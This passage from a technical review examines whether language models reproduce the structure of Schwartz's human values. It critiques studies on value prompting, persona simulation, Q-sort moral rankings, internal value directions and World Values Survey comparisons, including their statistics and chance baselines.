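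The paper defines similarity as 1 minus the disparity, although the caption of its results table calls it a correlation. Individual scores ranged from .71 to .88, which correspond to Procrustes correlations of .84 to .94. Unrelated maps of ten values score about .17 on average, and only 5% score above .37, so every score is far above chance. Larger and newer models didn't consistently score higher. Mixtral-8x7B averaged .87 across the five mixes, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged .77.

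As in the earlier study, there is no human ceiling. Data from the 49 cultural groups suggest a ceiling of about .91 for ten values, but this is only a rough guide for the 40-item version because those groups answered the PVQ-RR. By this rough standard, the best models come close to a typical human group and the worst fall well short.

Using unprompted runs to represent people with no dominant value gave a higher score than the equal mix in all seven models, so the gain is probably real, though small. The researchers conclude that unprompted models are the most effective way to simulate such people. This doesn't follow, because the unprompted runs may contribute very little. If they were identical and lay at the average of the value-prompted runs, adding any number of them would leave every correlation unchanged. Real people without a dominant value differ from one another, and the value map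 doesn't test whether the model reproduces those differences.

### From values to behaviour

*Teaching Values to Machines* also tested whether models told to hold a value link values to behaviour as people do. This is a harder test than reproducing the circle, since the prompts don't say how a person who values tradition would donate money or spend a weekend. The models answered five behaviour questionnaires. For each questionnaire, the researchers correlated every value with every behaviour and compared the correlations with human ones from published studies.

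| Questionnaire | People behind the human correlations | Average correlation with the human table | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping money or giving it to a partner and a charity | 46 Israeli business students | .78 | .59 to .88 |
| Everyday behaviour | Adults and students in four countries | .73 | .60 to .79 |
| Big Five personality traits | 246 Israeli psychology students | .64 | .55 to .71 |
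| Choice of charitable cause | 276 Australian and 1,042 American donors | .45 | .37 to .50 |
| Helping and sharing | 340 and 245 young Italians | .39 | −.04 to .60 |

These results are for the mix that includes the unprompted model, which was the best mix for the value map. Giving each value equal weight worked slightly better for behaviour.

The average of .73 for everyday behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire's items were written to express particular values. The donation and personality results depend less on such overlap between items and values. Together, the results suggest that the models know quite a lot about how people with different values behave.

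The paper's significance tests are much too lenient. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples, calculated a correlation in each, and used a *t*-test to check whether the average of the 100 differed from zero. The spread of the bootstrap results already estimates the standard error, but the *t*-test divides it by √100. A correlation only a fifth of a standard error above zero would therefore be significant at the 5% level, and with more bootstrap samples, even smaller correlations would be significant. The test is also unsuitable for the value maps because their chance level isn't zero.

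The questionnaire on helping and sharing gives each respondent one total score, so each human sample provides at most ten correlations, one per value. With ten independent pairs, a correlation must exceed .63 to be significant. None of the seven models' correlations reached that, yet the paper marks six as significant at the 1% level. Combining the two Italian samples could lower the threshold to about .44, which three models would pass. The high score on the money game is also uncertain, because correlations from 46 students have standard errors of about .15.

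In a further experiment, the models received a PVQ filled in by a value-prompted model instead of the value prompt, and had to infer the person's priorities from the 40 answers. The average correlation with human value–behaviour links fell from .59 to .42. GPT-OSS-120B's correlation rose slightly, from .66 to .68, but Qwen3-235B scored only .17. Some models can therefore infer a person's behaviour from a pattern of answers without seeing the name of a value, which is better evidence of structured knowledge than reproducing the circle is.

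### Simulated people are too consistent

A good match in the pattern of correlations can hide a large difference in their strength. In the idealised population described earlier, neighbouring values on a ten-value circle would correlate at .81 and opposites at −1. In Schwartz's Israeli students, measured across two questionnaires, power correlated .39 with its neighbour, achievement, and −.43 with universalism, on the opposite side of the circle. Real model runs contain noise, so their correlations will be weaker than in the idealised case. But Procrustes rotation rescales the maps, so neither study's structural score would show whether the correlations between the models' values were too strong.

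Research on political and social attitudes suggests that models might distort the structure of human beliefs. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, on 52 attitude questions. They gave the models characters based on demographic traits and measured constraint, which is how strongly a person's attitudes on some issues predict their attitudes on others. One measure was the share of variation along the most important dimension, and another was how strongly all the answers depended on one another.

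By these measures, the simulated people's beliefs were substantially more constrained than real people's. Controlling for the demographic traits reduced constraint far more for the simulated people than for real people, so the models seem to have based each character's beliefs on those traits. The models' output also exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones. That pattern would be a problem for simulating values, since a value circle needs two dimensions.

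Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found the same excess with newer models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people's. Two human samples differed by only a few per cent on this measure. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's.

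GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers tested in October 2026, was the most extreme on every measure. This might not be due to its greater ability, because it answered all of a character's questions in a single response, while the other two models' answers came from separate probabilities for each question. Seeing its earlier answers could have made it more consistent. Rozen and colleagues' main experiment also presented all the items together. When they gave the Llama models one item at a time, the disparities with value prompting were still low, at 0.14 to 0.18, but this comparison covers only the shape of the map, not the strength of the correlations.

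Making a model's answers more random weakens every correlation, including those that are too strong, but it also makes repeated answers less consistent. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again. Bang and colleagues tested higher temperatures, longer life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes. With one of the models, these changes cut the consistency of repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

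Their own method instead makes the characters differ from one another in stable ways. Each prompt states how closely the character follows politics, how important six of Schwartz's values are to them, and on which issues they disagree with their party. The researchers draw the importance of each value independently, so the prompts don't build in the value circle, and a character is as likely to prize both tradition and self-direction as any other combination. The researchers also adjust the answers to match published totals for each party.

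When consistency was about 90% of the human level, this method had a lower correlation error than every alternative in all six combinations of survey and open model. In one of those combinations, the selected version reduced correlations between unrelated issues to 1.10 times the human level, but its overall correlation error was 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two human samples.

These comparisons include a human standard, and *Plausible but Not Valid* adds a statistical one. It scored 37 models on how well they reproduced the answers of Lithuanian employees, combining six measures that included the correlations between items. The best model scored .81, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored .89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that copies each item's distribution and the correlations between items, scored .82 after the researchers fitted it to other respondents. Someone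 who already has human data may therefore gain little by using a language model to generate similar data. The case for value prompting is stronger where it predicts links that nobody has yet measured in people.

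## Do models' own rankings and internal representations match human value structure?

When a language model isn't told which value to hold, its value structure resembles the human one weakly at best. In the most direct test, *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, about half the Procrustes scores are no higher than unrelated maps could produce, and the highest scores mostly belong to models whose answers change a lot from run to run. Other researchers have recovered parts of Schwartz's circle from models' internal representations and free-form answers, but word meanings or the prompts could explain those results.

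### Sorting 140 moral statements

The study's ranking task, the Q-sort, comes from Q methodology, a technique developed by the psychologist William Stephenson. The researcher correlates each person's ranking with everyone else's, groups people with similar rankings, and works out a typical ranking for each group. Ordinary factor analysis instead groups questions that people answer alike.

Jingting Zheng and colleagues wrote 140 moral statements in English and asked 35 people and 12 models how far each statement was worth prioritising as a general principle. People sorted the statements into nine columns from −4 to +4, with 28 places in the middle column and eight at each end. Models listed the statements from highest to lowest priority, and a program divided each list into the same columns. Each model did this ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, giving 240 rankings in total.

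The people fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Each viewpoint has a typical ranking of the statements, and a statement's scores in the three rankings are its coordinates on a three-dimensional human map. The models' coordinates came from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the ten runs differ. The researchers compared the maps by Procrustes rotation and by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which used a Spearman correlation over the 9,730 distances between pairs of statements.

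The table gives each result at a temperature of 0, then at 0.7.

| Model | Average correlation between runs | Procrustes correlation with people | RSA correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .60, .77 | .37, .23 | .18, .15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | .86, .86 | .14, .20 | −.04, .07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | .79, .82 | .17, .12 | .05, .02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .76, .76 | .05, .05 | −.01, .06 |
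| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .997, .98 | .07, .04 | −.03, .03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1, .93 | none, .12 | none, .03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .55, .61 | .28, .34 | .03, .11 |
| GPT-5.1 | .47, .48 | .37, .37 | .11, .14 |
| GPT-5.2 | .73, .75 | .19, .16 | .03, .01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1, 1 | none | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 1, 1 | none | none |
| Qwen3-Max | .80, .87 | .24, .14 | .12, .02 |

Five of the 24 conditions have no score because the runs barely varied. This method therefore can't score a perfectly consistent model, even one that reproduced a human viewpoint exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs varied just enough to be scored. They had a correlation of .997, which is equivalent to about four of the 140 statements moving by one column, so the model's map depends on very few statements.

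### Half the scores are near chance

Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a chance level, a permutation test or a human-to-human ceiling. The researchers interpret scores near zero as weak correspondence, which is reasonable for RSA. But a Procrustes correlation can't be negative, so even unrelated maps score above zero.

Pairs of random three-dimensional maps of 140 points have an average Procrustes correlation of about .12 if all three dimensions are equally long, and about .08 if one dimension dominates the model's map. About 5% of random pairs exceed .17 in the first case and .14 in the second. These figures and the rest of this re-analysis are this report's own. Of the 19 defined scores, nine are below .17 and another is .174. The four scores for the Gemini 2.5 models are below both random averages.

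RSA scores for unrelated maps average about zero, with a standard deviation of roughly .04, so about 5% exceed .07. Six of the 19 scores exceed that threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1 pass both thresholds at both temperatures, so their match is probably not due to chance. The match is still poor, since a Procrustes correlation of .37 corresponds to a disparity of 0.86. Shuffling the statement labels on the actual maps would give more accurate thresholds.

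The scores also depend heavily on how consistent a model is. Across the 19 conditions, the Procrustes correlation with people tends to be higher when a model's runs agree less with each other (a correlation of −.82). Some conditions come from the same model, so they aren't independent, but a measure of how human a structure is shouldn't rise this strongly with inconsistency.

The researchers also compared each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. Across models, the median was .14 and the maximum .33. This score correlated −.41 with the Procrustes score, so models whose priorities were closer to those of humans tended to have maps that were less similar to the human ones. They conclude that structural similarity is more than the similarity of average rankings. Another explanation is that the human and model maps describe different things.

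### Why the two maps aren't comparable

The human map includes what people agree on, while the model map leaves out whatever the model's runs agree on. In all three human viewpoints, the statement that group loyalty doesn't excuse serious wrongdoing towards outsiders ranks high (+4, +3 and +2). The statement that fairness can require extra support for historically disadvantaged groups ranks low in all three (−3, −4 and −3), so the two statements are far apart on the human map.

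Suppose a model also put the first statement in the top column and the second in the bottom column in all ten runs. Principal component analysis normally subtracts each statement's average before analyzing variation. Neither statement would vary, so both would end up at the same central point. The model's placement of the two statements would match everyone's, but its map would show no distance between them.

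The paper doesn't say explicitly whether the researchers subtracted the averages, but they treat three runs as too few for a three-dimensional map. That is true of three differing runs only after the subtraction, which leaves two dimensions. (By the same rule, the scores they report for subsets of three runs are hard to interpret.)

The order of the statements could also produce part of the match. The list is arranged roughly by topic, from care and fairness at the start to the environment near the end. A statement's position in the list correlates .24, .26 and −.14 with the three human viewpoints. If a model's runs differed only in how closely they followed the list, its Procrustes correlation with people would be about .22, which is above chance. The paper does not mention shuffling the list. Repeating the task with the statements in a different order for each run would show whether the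 order matters.

Rewording the prompt also changed GPT-5.1's average ranking a great deal, but that check had too few runs to show how wording affects the map.

### What the human rankings measure

Some of the human rankings place principles that few people would object to in the lowest column, which suggests that participants misread the task. In the largest viewpoint, that column includes the statements that a society tolerating widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally and that very different pay for the same work is unjust. In the third viewpoint, it includes the statement that treating human life as a mere tool for economic gain is degrading.

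A likely explanation is that some participants rated the situation a statement condemns instead of the statement itself. This mistake was easy to make because participants were asked how much each statement was worth prioritising, but the instructions defined the lowest column as "extremely unacceptable". Also, only six of the 35 participants were native English speakers. If so, a model that understood the task better than the participants would get a lower score.

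The three viewpoints don't agree much with one another either. The typical rankings for Empathic Protection and Liberty & Accountability correlate at .35, and the other two pairs at .10 and −.02. By this standard, a model whose best correlation with a viewpoint is .14 isn't unusually far from people, but the standard is low because the method is designed to find viewpoints that differ.

The researchers tested the stability of the human result by repeating the analysis with one person left out each time. The three resulting viewpoints correlated .997, .981 and .950 on average with the originals, so no single person determined the result. Because each repetition kept 34 of the 35 original participants, the test doesn't show whether another 35 people would produce the same three viewpoints. Estimating a noise ceiling would require a second sample or a comparison of two halves of the original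 one.

### Some regions match better than others

The researchers repeated the RSA within regions of Schwartz's circle and found that a model could match people in one region but correlate weakly or even negatively with them in another. They argue that a single overall score can hide these local mismatches.

Their point is sound, but much of this variation could be noise. Self-enhancement has only eight statements, the minimum the researchers allowed, which gives 28 distances between pairs. The distances in two unrelated maps of eight points can easily have a correlation anywhere from about −.4 to .4. When the researchers divided the statements by the 19 refined values, only six values had enough statements to score.

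The statements also cover Schwartz's circle unevenly. Of the 140 statements, 56 concern universalism and 26 concern benevolence. None concern stimulation, humility or power over resources, and only one concerns hedonism. Even a very high score would therefore be weak evidence that a model reproduces the whole circle.

### The case for the design

Much of Zheng and colleagues' design is well justified. People and models sort the same statements under the same limits. Samples of a few dozen people are normal in Q methodology because it is meant to identify distinct viewpoints, not to estimate how common they are. To check that converting ranks into columns hadn't caused the results, they repeated the analysis on the original ranks. The two versions agreed closely, with correlations of about .85.

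They present the human map as a reference for this sample and these statements, and they don't claim it represents universal morality. They acknowledge that other people, languages or statements could produce a different map, that prompt wording affects the models' answers, and that they haven't tested whether a structural mismatch predicts behaviour.

For a fairer comparison, a researcher could use the same data but treat each model's average ranking as that of one more participant, then see which human viewpoint it matches most closely. This would work even for perfectly consistent models, and the researcher could compare each model's match with how closely individual people match the viewpoints. It would test whether a model shares a human set of priorities, but not whether its values vary together as they do across people.

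### Value directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for value structure in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for Schwartz's ten basic values. For each value, the researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of texts, one expressing the value and the other its opposite, with the situation and sentence structure as similar as possible. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the activations that the two kinds of text produced in the model under study, and took the direction that best separates them as the value's direction.

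They compared the ten directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, values from the same higher-order group tended to have similar directions. But so did some opposing values, including security and self-direction. They conclude that the model partly captures how values are related but doesn't replicate the human value system.

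This comparison was by eye, with no matrix of human correlations, permutation test or ceiling. Shuffling the ten value labels would be a better test of whether the groups match Schwartz's than comparing the similarities with those of random directions. The comparison with random directions wouldn't be enough, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular and nearly any two meaningful directions would be closer.

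The way the researchers found the directions may also explain why opposing values look similar. If texts that express a value tend to sound more approving than their counterparts, all ten directions will contain some of that approval, which raises every similarity. Subtracting the average of the ten directions would remove this shared part and might make security and self-direction less similar.

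The directions do affect what a model writes. When the researchers added them to the model's activations, three human judges found that 79% to 87% of the answers prioritised the intended value, compared with 30% to 43% when a prompt told the model to role-play someone with that value. But the directions seem closely tied to vocabulary. In another model, the direction for benevolence pointed most strongly to forms of "volunteer", and the one for hedonism to words such as "indulge" and "treats". The similarities may therefore reflect which values have related meanings.

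*Steering Geometry* (2026) reports a closer match, concluding that its directions for 20 values (the 19 refined ones plus objectivity) preserve Schwartz's circle. On its maps, values from the same quarter of the circle cluster together, and conservation is separate from openness to change. These maps come from the best-performing of the study's configurations, which could make the match look better than it typically is. They also use t-SNE, which preserves close neighbours much better than large distances, so they are weak evidence about which values are opposites.

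A more detailed comparison with human judgements, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), covers 23 models and ten moral categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations. The researchers represented each category by the average activation for its most typical actions, and tested whether the models preserved people's judgements of how typical other actions were. The peak correlations averaged .37 and never exceeded .55, and using the peak would have raised the correlation expected by chance. Correlations were on average .10 higher for vices than for virtues. They measure agreement within each category, so they don't test how one value relates to another. But they suggest that a model can distinguish kindness from cruelty and still differ from people about which acts are the clearest examples of each.

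### Factors from models' own answers

A comparison based on Schwartz's values can't reveal a structure that people don't have. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore started from text written by models. They used other language models to identify the values expressed in it, then removed near-duplicates, which left 123 values. They then gave 33 models 21 prompts each, producing 693 simulated respondents. Each respondent answered 123 requests for advice, and a language model scored the answers for every value.

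Principal component analysis reduced the 123 values to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. The researchers say that the five factors form a circle, as Schwartz's values do. This is hard to test because five factors have only ten correlations among them. The circular model in its most flexible form has at least ten adjustable parameters, so it could fit almost any data.

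The correlations between the five factors and Schwartz's ten values are more informative.

| Schwartz value | Social responsibility | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | .41 | .18 |
| Self-direction | .05 | .60 |
| Stimulation | .04 | .58 |
| Achievement | .01 | .24 |
| Hedonism | −.30 | .49 |
| Power | −.35 | .16 |
| Conformity | −.12 | −.72 |
| Tradition | .19 | −.57 |
| Security | .32 | −.78 |
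| Benevolence | .65 | .09 |

If the two columns are used as coordinates, the ten values lie around the centre in the order shown. This is almost exactly Schwartz's order. Swapping achievement with hedonism, and moving security back past tradition and conformity, would make it perfect. That takes three moves, and by Schwartz's own standard a random arrangement would rarely need fewer than five. (This re-analysis is also this report's own, and it uses only the first two of the five factors.)

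However, the circle probably comes from the prompts. Nineteen of the 21 prompts told the model to value one of Schwartz's 19 refined values, using the same phrases as Rozen and colleagues' value prompts. Of the other two, one named animal welfare and one named no value. The result is therefore further evidence that value prompting produces the human circle, this time in written advice instead of questionnaire ratings. The 693 respondents are also far from independent, since they are combinations of only 33 models and 21 prompts.

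Ye and colleagues emphasise where the structures differ. Rationality correlated below .50 with every Schwartz value, which they see as a divergence from the human value system. But they had no human respondents, and people's answers to the same questions might also have produced a rationality factor.

They also claim that their five factors fit the models' answers better than Schwartz's values do. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .90, their system scored .68, Schwartz's four higher-order groups .56 and his ten values .23, so all three fit badly. On another common index, which measures misfit, Schwartz's groups did slightly better than the new system (.10 against .12). The method of comparison also favoured the new factors, because the researchers derived them from half of the data and removed values that didn't fit clearly, but assigned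 all the values to Schwartz's categories by the similarity of their names.

### Models and World Values Survey respondents

*Do LLMs Have Values?*, the largest comparison of models with people, mostly concerns value profiles. It compares 106 models with about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The models answered 242 survey questions in 625 invented situations, which combined different levels of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and hierarchy. The researchers converted both sets of answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values.

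They then measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of scores would have to move and change shape to become the other. For two normally distributed clouds, its square is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices. The first term compares value profiles. The second compares both how much the scores vary and how they vary together, so only part of it concerns value structure.

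Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other (at most 0.484). This strict human standard makes the finding more convincing than a raw distance would. But about 92% of the squared gap came from differences in average scores, so the result shows that models have unusual priorities and gives little evidence about whether their values relate to each other as human values do.

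The distance can detect a difference in structure, but large differences in averages easily hide it. Suppose two groups have the same averages on two values and a standard deviation of 1 on each, but the values correlate at .50 in one group and −.50 in the other. The distance between the groups is .73, the same as if their structures were identical and one average differed by .73. Reporting the second term separately, after giving every value the same spread, would come closer to comparing value structures.

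Even that comparison would have problems, because human scores vary across people, whereas a model's scores vary across situations. Each model score is also an average over the model's possible answers, weighted by probability, while each person gave only one answer per question. Averaging removes random variation, which may partly explain why 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country.

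The way the researchers scored the survey could also make the structures look more alike than they are. The World Values Survey wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values, so the researchers used five language models to decide which values each question reflects. Some questions count towards several values. If one question raises the scores for both security and conformity, those scores will tend to correlate in both people and models, even if answers to the other questions are unrelated.
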